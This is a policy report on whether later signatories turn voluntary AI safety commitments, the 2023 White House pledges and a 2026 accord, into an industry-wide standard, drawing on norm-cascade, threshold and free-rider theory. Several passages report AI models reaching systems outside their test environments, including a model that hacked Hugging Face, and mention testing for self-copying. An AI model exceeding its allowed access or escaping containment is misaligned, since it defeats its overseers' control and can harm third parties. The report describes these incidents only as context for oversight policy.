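# Whether later signatories turn voluntary AI commitments into a standard for every company

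## What the White House asked for, and which companies joined when

A voluntary AI commitment is a company's public promise to follow stated practices in building or selling artificial intelligence. The promise itself carries no legal penalty for breaking it. The Biden administration obtained the first major set of these promises from seven American companies in July 2023, and the Trump administration obtained another from six in September 2026. Both times, the first to sign were prominent firms, and someone involved in the signing talked about the rest of the industry joining later.

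Later signatures might turn a promise by a few firms into a standard that every AI company has to meet, whether or not it signed. Or a company might gain a better reputation by signing but change nothing. It is also possible that the number of signatories hardly matters, because a company that never signed will change its conduct only when a legislature, a court or a large customer makes it.

### Three meanings of "standard"

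People who say that a pledge has "become the standard" can mean quite different things. One is that it has become a social norm, a shared expectation about how companies of a given kind should behave, backed by approval and disapproval. For example, if most AI companies publish a safety report with each new model, journalists, researchers and the companies' own employees get used to seeing one, and a firm that publishes nothing gets bad press.

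If a hospital refuses to buy any model that comes without a safety report, or an insurer refuses to cover such a model, the report has become a condition of doing business. A company without one loses the sale, even if nobody disapproves of it. The report becomes a legal duty if a legislature requires it, or if a judge treats what careful companies usually do as evidence of what this company should have done.

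All of these fit one definition. A standard others must meet is a practice that a company suffers for lacking, whether through a damaged reputation, lost customers or legal liability, even if it never signed anything. But the pressure comes from different people in each case, and a company can ignore some of them more easily than others. A little-known firm that sells software to other firms can withstand a hostile newspaper article more easily than the loss of its customers. So evidence for one kind of standard is weak evidence for another, and a few critical headlines about a company that didn't sign show a norm at most.

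In this report, first signatories are the companies that a government names when it announces a set of commitments. A later joiner is a company that adopts the same commitments afterwards, and a non-signer is one that could have adopted them but has not. Under open membership, any company may join by declaring that it accepts the text, and nobody checks its conduct first. A sanction is any penalty for breaking a commitment, such as public naming, expulsion or a fine.

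Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint, or from the good name of a pledge, without sharing the burden. When rivals spend money making AI safer and more trusted, non-signers can share in that trust. Later joiners can benefit from the pledge's good name. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time.

### The eight commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, traced the text of the commitments to a meeting there in May, after which the companies and the administration traded drafts and proposals. The administration said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023), the fact sheet that accompanied the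 signing, that it had also consulted twenty foreign governments.

The full text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it the companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous failures ("red-teaming");
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against thieves and disloyal insiders;
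4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them;
6. publish reports on what each new model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises vary widely in how easily they can be checked. An outsider can check whether a company rewards people for reporting flaws. It is much harder to say what would break the eighth promise, which describes work that many AI companies would want to advertise anyway. White House officials conceded to Diamond that some of the companies already did some of what they were promising. According to Diamond, the new part was that all seven agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

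The commitments also had gaps. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed that the promise to mark AI-generated content covers sound and images but apparently leaves out text. They also found nothing on how a company should decide whether to let the public download a model's weights, and nothing explicit on how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. Read literally, the first commitment would allow a company to release a model even if testing found something alarming.

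O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In an NPR report, Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, promised to "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, and added that legislation was needed too. But other officials admitted to Diamond that no enforcement mechanism existed. In the vocabulary above, the 2023 commitments had no sanction of their own beyond the embarrassment a broken promise might bring.

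The commitments include a duration clause, under which the companies "intend" to keep to them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. The clause contains no end date or procedure for leaving. It also doesn't specify whose regulations would count, so it is unclear whether a law in a single American state could release a company from a promise made to the federal government. The word "intend" makes the promise slightly weaker than "undertake" would.

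Still, the clause fits how the administration described the commitments. In its preamble, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran AI policy, described them to Diamond as a bridge. Under this plan, the commitments would serve until Congress legislated for the companies that had not signed.

### Who joined, and how

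Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, which made sixteen.

| Round | Companies | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More powerful than the industry's current frontier |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | More powerful than the company's own best model |
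| July 2024 | Apple | Not specified in the announcement |

Some companies in the September group, such as Cohere and Stability AI, train their own general-purpose models. Others are better known for chips (Nvidia), business software (Palantir and Salesforce) or training data (Scale AI). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on their public conduct. It noted that some of the promises look inappropriate for some of the companies, giving the example of tighter security around model weights at companies that largely do not develop models.

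That mismatch suggests there was no entry test, or at least none that checked whether the promises suited the company making them. Membership was probably open in spirit, but the July text contains no invitation to join and no procedure for joining. In its September fact sheet, the White House wrote that it had "secured a second round" of commitments, and cabinet-level officials convened the new signatories. This looks more like recruitment than a public register that any firm could sign. The record does not show whether the White House approached all eight companies, whether some asked to join, or whether it turned any away.

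The list of signatories doesn't show whether a company asked to join or was invited, but the difference matters. A company that asks to join has presumably felt some pressure from customers, critics or its own staff, which would be a sign of a norm at work. One that accepts an invitation from the president's chief of staff may just want to stay on good terms with the government.

The White House gave even less detail about Apple. It announced the company's signature in one sentence of a long document, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which mostly covers what federal agencies had done under the president's 2023 executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues place the signature after the launch of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of generative AI features. By then, a year after the first signing, Apple had begun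 selling the kind of product the commitments were about.

President Biden's executive order ended with the change of administration, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments. No regulation of the kind described in the July clause had released the companies by then, so under the clause's terms the commitments continued.

### What officials said about everyone else

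The White House's exact words were more cautious than the 2023 news coverage, which can easily give the impression that the whole industry was told to follow. Most of those words do not come from the signed document.

White House officials came closest to calling for more signatures on Thursday 20 July 2023, the day before the signing, when they briefed reporters by telephone. According to Michigan Public, they would not confirm that any other company was about to join. One unnamed official said, "We expect that other companies will see how they also have an obligation" to meet the standards of safety, security and trust. The official described signing as a choice: "they may choose — and we welcome them choosing — joining these commitments." Diamond quotes the same remark with "would welcome" instead of "welcome", and paraphrases the officials as hoping that others would sign.

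The official expected other companies to recognise an obligation and invited them to sign. The hope mentioned in the reporting is a reporter's summary. As far as these reports show, nobody on the call said that other companies must sign, or that they would.

The official was making two separate claims. One is that the obligation already exists and covers companies that have signed nothing, which is quite an ambitious claim about a norm to make on the eve of the first signing. The other is that joining is optional. A company could accept the obligation, run its own safety tests and publish its own reports, and still decline to join without contradicting anything the official said.

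The written documents contain even less of an appeal to other companies. In the July fact sheet, the White House described itself as "encouraging this industry to uphold the highest standards", which addressed the whole industry but was about conduct, not signing. The September fact sheet has no appeal. By July 2024 the tone had changed somewhat, and the White House announced that Apple's signature was "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation." This was a rare direct claim that a late signature strengthens the commitments themselves, but the announcement gives no evidence for it and no explanation of how it would work.

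Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, was among those uneasy about the arrangement from the start. He complained in the Michigan Public report that established firms can shape such agreements to suit themselves while "the newcomers don't have a say." The companies that joined in September 2023 are a test of that worry, because they signed a slightly different text from the first seven.

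### How the text changed between July and September

The July and September versions contain the same eight promises under nearly identical headings, but their paragraphs on scope differ in which models they cover. In the July version, commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, and DALL-E 2 for images, as examples of that frontier. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies the promises to anything more powerful than the signing company's own "current most advanced model".

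To illustrate the effect, suppose a single score measured how powerful a model is (neither text includes one), and the industry's best released model scores 100. Another company, whose best model scores 60, is about to release one that scores 75.

The new model falls outside the scope of the July text, since 75 is less than 100. That exempts it from the five of the eight commitments that depend on scope: red-teaming, protecting weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking sound and images, and publishing reports. The company is still committed to sharing information, researching societal risks and working on society's great challenges, but breaches of these three commitments would be the hardest to prove. If the company always stayed slightly behind the leaders, it could release better and better models for years without the commitments ever requiring it to test or report on any of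 them.

The September text covers the same model, since 75 is more than 60, and all five commitments apply. They apply again when the company later releases a model that scores 80. Neither version covers a small, cheap model that scores 50.

The change makes no difference to a company in the lead, because its own best model is the industry frontier and both tests cover the same models. The further behind a company is, the more the September wording adds. The models that the July text gives as examples all came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and none came from the eight companies that signed in September. If those eight had signed the July text, most of them would probably have promised very little about the models they were going to release. This is the most likely reason for the change, though the White House did not explain it in the September text or the fact sheet.

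The word "current", which appears in both versions, is ambiguous. It might refer to the date of signing, in which case the July threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 permanently, and a slower company comes within the scope once it passes that level, however far ahead its rivals are. Or it might refer to the date of each new release, in which case the threshold rises with the industry and only a model that outperforms all existing ones counts. The list of named models favours the first reading a little and the word "frontier" favours the second, but the text doesn't settle the question. By 2026 the two readings give very different results, because many models outperform GPT-4 but few outperform every model before them.

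The September version is also looser in places. It adds near the top that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". The promises on red-teaming and the forum for sharing information now apply in a manner consistent with privacy law, regulation and contractual obligations. The list of dangers that testers should look for, which includes help with biological weapons and a model's capacity to copy itself, is now qualified by "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Some of these changes are sensible, since an image generator doesn't need to be tested for its ability to run a laboratory. But each qualification also gives a company a reason to do less, and the company decides what is relevant.

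So the companies that joined later got an easier deal than the founders in only one respect. Their text left them more room to argue about what they had to do for each model, but it also covered more of their models.

The published documents don't make clear whether the new scope also bound the first seven companies. The September text lists no companies, and in the accompanying fact sheet the White House presents only the eight newcomers as making the promises. Neither document records that Amazon, Google or the rest of the first seven accepted the new wording. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" when it announced the second round, which suggests a single set of commitments with a revised scope. The safest reading, however, is that two versions have existed side by side since September 2023. It is also unclear which version Apple accepted.

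This makes little practical difference for OpenAI, which made the first model on the July list. It could matter more for Meta, Microsoft and Inflection. None of their models are among the July examples, and a new model from any of the three could have been its maker's best yet and still have fallen short of the industry frontier.

### The White House Accord of 2026

The second set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that President Trump posted on the evening of 29 September 2026, after giving a lunch for technology executives in the East Room of the White House. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives who signed alongside the president: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of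 Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

The idea came from Zuckerberg, one of the signatories. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, reports that Zuckerberg had been sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, then discussed the idea with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording. The text took about a week, compared with a couple of months of negotiation for the 2023 text.

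The accord consists mainly of four layers of oversight, each checking the one below it. First, a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. This monitoring covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as worded in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check the same things. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them.

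The line about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environments meant to contain them, as Mascellino recounts.

The accord focuses more than the 2023 commitments did on who checks whom. Coverage of the accord mentions no duty to publish anything, whereas companies promised public reports in the sixth commitment of 2023. This matters to outsiders who want to know whether a company has kept its word, because an auditor who reports to the board need not report to the public. However, outsiders can more easily find out whether a board committee exists than whether a company has "prioritised" research.

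The accord has no penalties and no timeline, according to Stan. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to Mascellino, the signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, and commit to them regardless. Even on the day of the accord, people close to it disagreed about its significance. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

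The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish "standards and best practices". This may turn out to be the most important sentence in the document, or it may come to nothing. The four layers are only headings at present, so someone has to decide what an outside auditor should examine, how often, and what counts as a pass. If the six companies do that work together, buyers or regulators may one day apply the result to other companies. But Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that a startup called AIUC had already published a framework for AI safety audits, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American corporations. Those corporations buy AI, so they could make a standard they helped write a condition of doing business more directly than the six could.

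The 2026 accord is worded more broadly than the 2023 commitments, which apply to "companies making this commitment", a phrase that recurs throughout the text. By Mascellino's account, the accord sets out what companies training and deploying frontier models should do, and does not limit this to signatories. Deutscher quotes another line from it: "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This could equally be read as a norm for the whole industry or as a statement that each company should look after itself, which is close to what the president said about self-policing.

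Zuckerberg, whose company had drafted the text, was the one who talked about others joining. Outside the White House, in a remark that Stan reproduces, he called the document "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". "Could" expresses only a possibility, which is weaker than the unnamed official's "expect" of 2023.

At least two large companies, Microsoft and Amazon, had the chance to sign that same day but did not, although both had been among the first seven signatories in 2023. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch with the president. Nvidia, which had joined after the first group in 2023, was among the first to sign in 2026, as was xAI, which appears in none of the three earlier rounds. Signing one set of commitments evidently did not oblige a company to sign the next.

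It is also unclear whether anyone else has signed since. Reports from the days around the signing name no seventh company and describe no procedure for joining. They quote President Trump on a possible ten-person AI safety committee and on plans to appoint an "AI czar", but they include no White House request for more signatures and no White House comment on the two companies that had stayed out.

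## The case that each new signatory makes the commitments harder to refuse

When Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments, its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company looked forward to "their broad adoption by industry". FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* carried his statement alongside one from Nick Clegg of Meta, who called the commitments an important first step and a model for other governments. Wider adoption would also have helped both companies commercially, because their rivals would have had the same costs. Microsoft has since stayed out of the 2026 accord, which is somewhat at odds with Smith's statement.

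Officials also described the 2023 signing as a beginning. Zients told NPR that it was "a good start, but it's just a start", as Michigan Public reported. In the preamble to the commitments, the White House wrote that companies developing AI have "a profound obligation to behave responsibly". Biden likewise spoke of an obligation to make sure the technology is safe before releasing it to the public (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). If companies have this duty whether or not they sign, one that refuses has to explain why the duty doesn't apply to it, or why these promises are the wrong way to meet it.

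In 2026 the executives made similar claims. Zuckerberg remarked that the whole industry could come to the accord, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Jensen Huang said developers were "moving together as one". Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls the accord the Joint Commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he wrote that it "charts a path toward a self-regulation standard" for frontier AI. He thought it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

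It isn't obvious how six signatures would put pressure on a seventh company. To explain it, supporters can draw on two older theories, one about how norms spread between countries and one about how people decide to join a crowd.

### From a few advocates to a habit

The first theory comes from political science. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. Advocates first persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have adopted it, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which the early adopters press the rest to follow. In the last stage, the practice is so routine that hardly anyone discusses it.

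Their main example is votes for women. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from campaigners at home, but afterwards countries did so even without it.

In the first stage for AI, researchers, officials and a few executives would argue for safety tests or outside audits, and companies would sign after someone lobbied them directly. Most of what we know about the White House rounds fits this description. Officials convened the September 2023 group, and Huang gathered support for the 2026 accord among the lunch guests.

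Advocates also need an organisation to work from. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that, unlike the White House lists, has an entry test. Under the rules in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to contribute to joint work. But the Forum defines frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excludes any company that trails the leaders. The Forum's members could work out what good practice is, but someone else would have to persuade the rest of the industry.

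In the second stage, companies that nobody had lobbied would ask to join, and those outside would start to explain why they hadn't. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as some of the best evidence that a norm exists. The United States, for instance, gave reasons for continuing to use land mines in South Korea, which it would hardly have done if nobody had thought land mines were wrong. Similarly, a company that says its model is too weak to need a safety report has more or less accepted that a stronger model would need one. Still, the United States went on using the mines, so an explanation isn't evidence that the norm is being followed.

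By the third stage, signing would no longer be news. A start-up's engineers would test its models because they had learned to do so in their training or last job, as doctors learn to put life first, and leaving out the tests would look like a mistake. AI companies have clearly not reached this stage with outside audits, or they would have had little reason to promise them at the White House.

The tipping point is much harder to locate. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, as a tentative hypothesis, that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. Sixty states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and by their count 124 had accepted the treaty that December. It's unclear which companies to count when applying this threshold to AI. If twelve companies train frontier models and several thousand sell products built on them, four signatures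 would be a third of the first group but a negligible share of the second.

Which companies sign also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm's purpose would fail without it. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they made mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. If the purpose of a commitment is to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons, the critical companies are those with the most capable models, and a dozen signatures from makers of customer-service software would add very little. But a norm can spread without every critical actor. The mine ban spread even though the United States refused to join, so the absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the 2026 accord doesn't rule out its spread.

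Finnemore and Sikkink give three motives for following earlier adopters of a norm: the wish to be seen as legitimate, to belong, and to be well thought of. Businesses have similar motives, since a company needs regulators and customers to trust it, its executives know their counterparts at rival firms, and its staff want to be proud of where they work. The theory also implies that those least secure about their reputation should be the keenest to adopt a new norm. The 2026 accord fits this quite well, since half of its corporate signatories had recently disclosed hacking incidents involving their own models. However, a company that wanted good publicity and planned no changes would have signed at the same time.

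Even under this theory, many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the campaign against alcohol, which failed to win over enough countries, though many of the same people ran the campaign for women's votes. They also report arguments that clear and specific norms do better than vague ones. If those arguments are right, the accord's call for an outside auditor has better prospects than the 2023 promise to prioritize research on societal risks.

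### Ten companies and one gap

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why tipping points are so hard to predict. He looked at decisions such as whether to join a riot or a strike, where the costs and benefits to each person depend on how many others take part. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who have to join before that person will, because only then do the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs.

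Suppose ten companies are deciding whether to sign a pledge, and each has a threshold, the number of other companies that must sign before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The company with threshold 0 signs first. Its signature is enough for the company with threshold 1, and those two signatures are enough for the company with threshold 2. This continues until the most cautious company, with threshold 9, is the tenth to sign.

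Now suppose that the company with threshold 1 wants to see two signatures first, so the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first company still signs, but nobody is willing to be second. The pledge ends up with one signatory instead of ten, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter wrote the process as an equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the group that has joined after t rounds, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Joining stops when F(r) = r, meaning everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined. In the second group, one company in ten has signed, and only that one has a threshold of a tenth or less, so F(0.1) = 0.1 and no other company joins.

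Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 people. He imagined newspapers describing one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds differed by a single person. It would be just as easy to write that the AI industry had united behind a pledge, or that it had rejected one, when the companies' attitudes were almost the same in both cases. **The number of signatories reveals little about how close the rest are to joining.**

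This can help or hinder the people who want more signatures. In the second group, if officials persuade any one of the nine remaining companies to sign, the count rises to two, the companies with a threshold of 2 follow, and eventually all ten sign, so persuading one company adds nine signatures. A third group might have one company with a threshold of 0 and nine with a threshold of 5. Officials would have to persuade four of those nine before the last five signed on their own. Both groups start with one signatory, so nobody could tell them apart from the list of signatories.

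Under this model, a government might also have reason to prefer a joint ceremony. If seven companies will each sign only when six others do, none will go first, so they would never sign one at a time. Signing on the same day meets every company's condition.

In the ten months after the second round, only Apple joined the 2023 list. The remaining companies may have been waiting for a far longer list, or for just one more name, or officials may have stopped asking. To find out, a researcher would need interviews or internal documents showing what those companies were waiting for, or at least evidence of whether a particular signature led others to join without being asked.

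The model has limits. In its basic form, all participants count equally and nobody leaves after joining, whereas a cloud company probably cares more about what Microsoft does than about what Adobe does. Real groups may also be less fragile than the example implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. For example, a company that was waiting for two signatures might sign after one because its new chief executive likes the idea, allowing the chain to continue. They also examined how collective action can succeed in groups with only a weak interest in it, so a long list of signatories doesn't prove that they are enthusiastic.

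### How one signature puts pressure on the next company

Granovetter started from people's preferences and did not try to explain them. One AI company's signature might make it harder for another to stay out, for several reasons.

The simplest argument is that each new signature removes an excuse for refusing. A company can say that outside audits are too slow, or that they would expose trade secrets. That is plausible while nobody has promised an audit, but less so once a direct competitor has, especially one that is smaller and has less money. But a signature shows only that the competitor's lawyers and executives thought the promise was manageable. If the competitor never goes through with the audit, the excuse is as plausible as before.

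Each signature also makes the remaining non-signers easier to name. If eighteen companies out of twenty have signed, a headline can name the other two, but nobody will print a list of eighteen non-signers. In 2026, the headline of Stan's article named Microsoft and Amazon as the companies that hadn't signed. Only six companies had signed, so the reason can't be that few non-signers were left. Microsoft and Amazon are famous, and each had someone at the lunch. An obscure company would probably have escaped notice, and might still do so after a dozen more signatures. Being named also doesn't necessarily harm a company.

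A third kind of pressure comes from having different types of companies sign. If only chatbot makers have signed, a company that sells chips or office software can say that the commitments were written for somebody else. The second round in 2023 made that harder to say because it included Nvidia and Salesforce. Another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, drew a wider range of companies. Tech Monitor reported that more than a dozen, including Google, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks on the risks of their new models and to stop developing any whose risks they could not reduce. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was pleased that companies from around the world had signed but added that regulation would have to accompany the pledge.

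However, a variety of signatories can be misleading, because drafters can make a text suit many kinds of company by letting each one decide what it requires. The White House added several qualifications of this sort for the second round. A chipmaker's signature on such a text is weak evidence that its demanding parts are practical for a chipmaker.

Finally, a shared pledge gives buyers and investors questions they can ask every company. Without one, a bank choosing an AI supplier has to work out for itself what good safety practice is, and each supplier can answer in its own terms. With the 2026 accord, the bank can ask whether an independent auditor has examined the supplier's controls and whether a board committee received the results. Each new signatory makes it more normal to ask and makes "no" a more surprising answer. Investors also have reasons to ask. According to Duball, Anthropic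 warned in its share-offering prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This pressure could work even if the public had never heard of the accord, but only if buyers ask and some are prepared to choose another supplier.

### When companies promise what they already do

One objection to this case is that companies sign up to what they already do. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the 2023 commitments, apart from watermarking, were "relatively easy to fulfill", since many established companies already paid outsiders to test their systems and some already published papers on the risks of their research. The 2026 accord is open to the same objection. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies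 were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had promised them before.

At least some of the promises probably went beyond what companies were already doing. FedScoop reports that a White House official said in 2023 that some of the commitments would change what the companies were doing, though it gives no names or examples. If every company had promised only what it already did, new signatures would not be evidence of whether the practices can spread.

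A pledge changes conduct if the company does something after signing that it would not otherwise have done, and records conduct if the company would have done the same anyway. The date a practice began helps show which happened but doesn't settle it. A company that hired outside testers a year before signing was not responding to the pledge, but one that hired them a month afterwards may have been planning to for a long time. It would help to know what similar companies that didn't sign were doing in the same period.

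A commitment that describes what one company already does may require another to change. Suppose that a leading company already spends $5 million a year on outside testing and a smaller one spends nothing. The leader can sign at no extra cost, but the smaller company would have to start paying for tests if it signed and kept its word. The objection that companies only promise what they already do is therefore strongest against the first signatories, who had the most influence over the text and could leave out whatever they disliked. The theory of norms would predict roughly this pattern, because the first to adopt a practice usually believe in it already. Supporters need to show that the companies joining later had to do something new. If those companies also wait to sign until they happen to comply, the list of signatories will grow without changing anyone's conduct.

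Even a pledge that only records what a company already does may have some value, because it can make the practice harder to abandon. A company that wants to save its $5 million can cancel the tests as an ordinary budget decision before it signs, but afterward it has to break a public promise to do so. A journalist can quote the promise, a rival's salesperson can mention it to customers, and the company's own staff can cite it in meetings. Finnemore and Sikkink describe much of the work of promoting norms as pointing out the gap between what leaders said and what they did.

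An episode at OpenAI shows how staff might use such a promise. On the day of the accord, according to Duball's summary, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' worries about the security of its models months before one of the models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, the employees could accuse their managers of poor judgement. If the company ignored such worries again, they could also accuse it of breaking its promise of internal checks under the accord.

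But a company suffers for quitting a practice only if somebody notices, and the accord apparently doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to Rugaber and colleagues. If that person publishes which companies have had their audits, dropping the audits will be embarrassing. If not, a company could probably stop them without anyone outside finding out for years.

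## The case that open membership invites free-riding

A company can free-ride on a pledge by staying out while its rivals limit themselves, or by signing and enjoying the good name without changing anything. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. If officials and journalists praise every company that signs, staying out becomes less attractive, but the praise also rewards companies that sign and change nothing.

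### Why a company would stay out

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of free-riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each benefits from the others' efforts whether or not they contribute. A small group may manage anyway, but in a large one someone usually has to force people to contribute or offer them a benefit that only contributors receive.

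Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to delay every new model until outside testers have finished with it. One company's delay is worth 3 to each of the ten, itself included, because fewer accidents mean more trust in the whole industry. The delay costs that company 10.

| Companies holding back | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
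| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

If all ten companies hold back, each receives 30, gives up 10 and is left with 20. A lone defector receives 27 from the other nine and gives up nothing, so it is 7 better off. Defecting gains a company 7 however many others hold back, because a company that holds back always gives up 10 and gets only 3 back from its own restraint. If every company follows this reasoning, none holds back and all end up with 0.

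*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contains a version of this argument for advanced AI. One developer's carelessness could devastate the industry, but its competitors would bear most of the harm, so a self-interested developer will take less care than would be best for the industry as a whole.

### Why four companies might stay together

Now suppose the deal lapses if fewer than four companies take part. With exactly four, each member gets 2 and each of the six companies outside gets 12. No member leaves, because leaving would end the deal and reduce its payoff to 0. A fifth member would get only 5, so none of the six joins. Together the ten companies get 80, when they could have had 200.

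The test of stability here comes from research on cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices up. Firms outside a cartel earn more than its members because they sell at the same high price without cutting their output. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) defined a cartel as internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. The paper proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel, though it may be small. In the paper's worked example, the stable cartel has three members, no matter how many other firms are in the industry.

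The economist George Stigler observed that the promoter of a merger gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A company might likewise sincerely praise a pledge it has no intention of joining.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) applies similar reasoning to treaties between countries. In the version of its model that matches this example, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each participant. Here, 10 divided by 3 is 3.33, so the stable number is four.

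Setting the minimum at ten would not keep all ten companies in the deal. If they believed the rule would be enforced, each would stay, because it would get 20 inside the deal and 0 without it. But if one left, the other nine could still get 17 each by carrying on, so they would have good reason to rewrite the rule. A company thinking of leaving knows this, so the threat to end the deal doesn't deter it. With a minimum of four, the threat is believable, because if one of the four left, the other three would lose 1 each by continuing.

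Barrett drew a gloomy conclusion from this: cooperation is hardest to sustain when there is most to gain from it. If each company's restraint were worth 6 to everyone instead of 3, the stable number would fall to two, although all ten could have had 50 each. If it were worth only 1.2, nine companies would take part, but full participation would bring each of them just 2. **A long list of signatories may mean that the promise achieves very little.**

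Some treaties set a minimum number of members. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes a locust-control agreement between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan that ends if membership falls below three, unless the remaining two decide to continue. The International Plant Protection Convention has no minimum and had 81 signatories when the chapter was written, but its obligations were weak.

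To bring in a fifth company, and each one after it, someone has to offer a benefit worth more than 7 that outsiders don't receive. The obvious benefit is a good reputation. A penalty of more than 7 for staying out would have the same effect.

### Signing for the good name

*The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) treats a voluntary programme as a club. Its members produce something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air, and in return only they may use the programme's name. Economists call the name a club good, because outsiders can't use it but one member's use doesn't stop another's. A golf course is a more familiar example.

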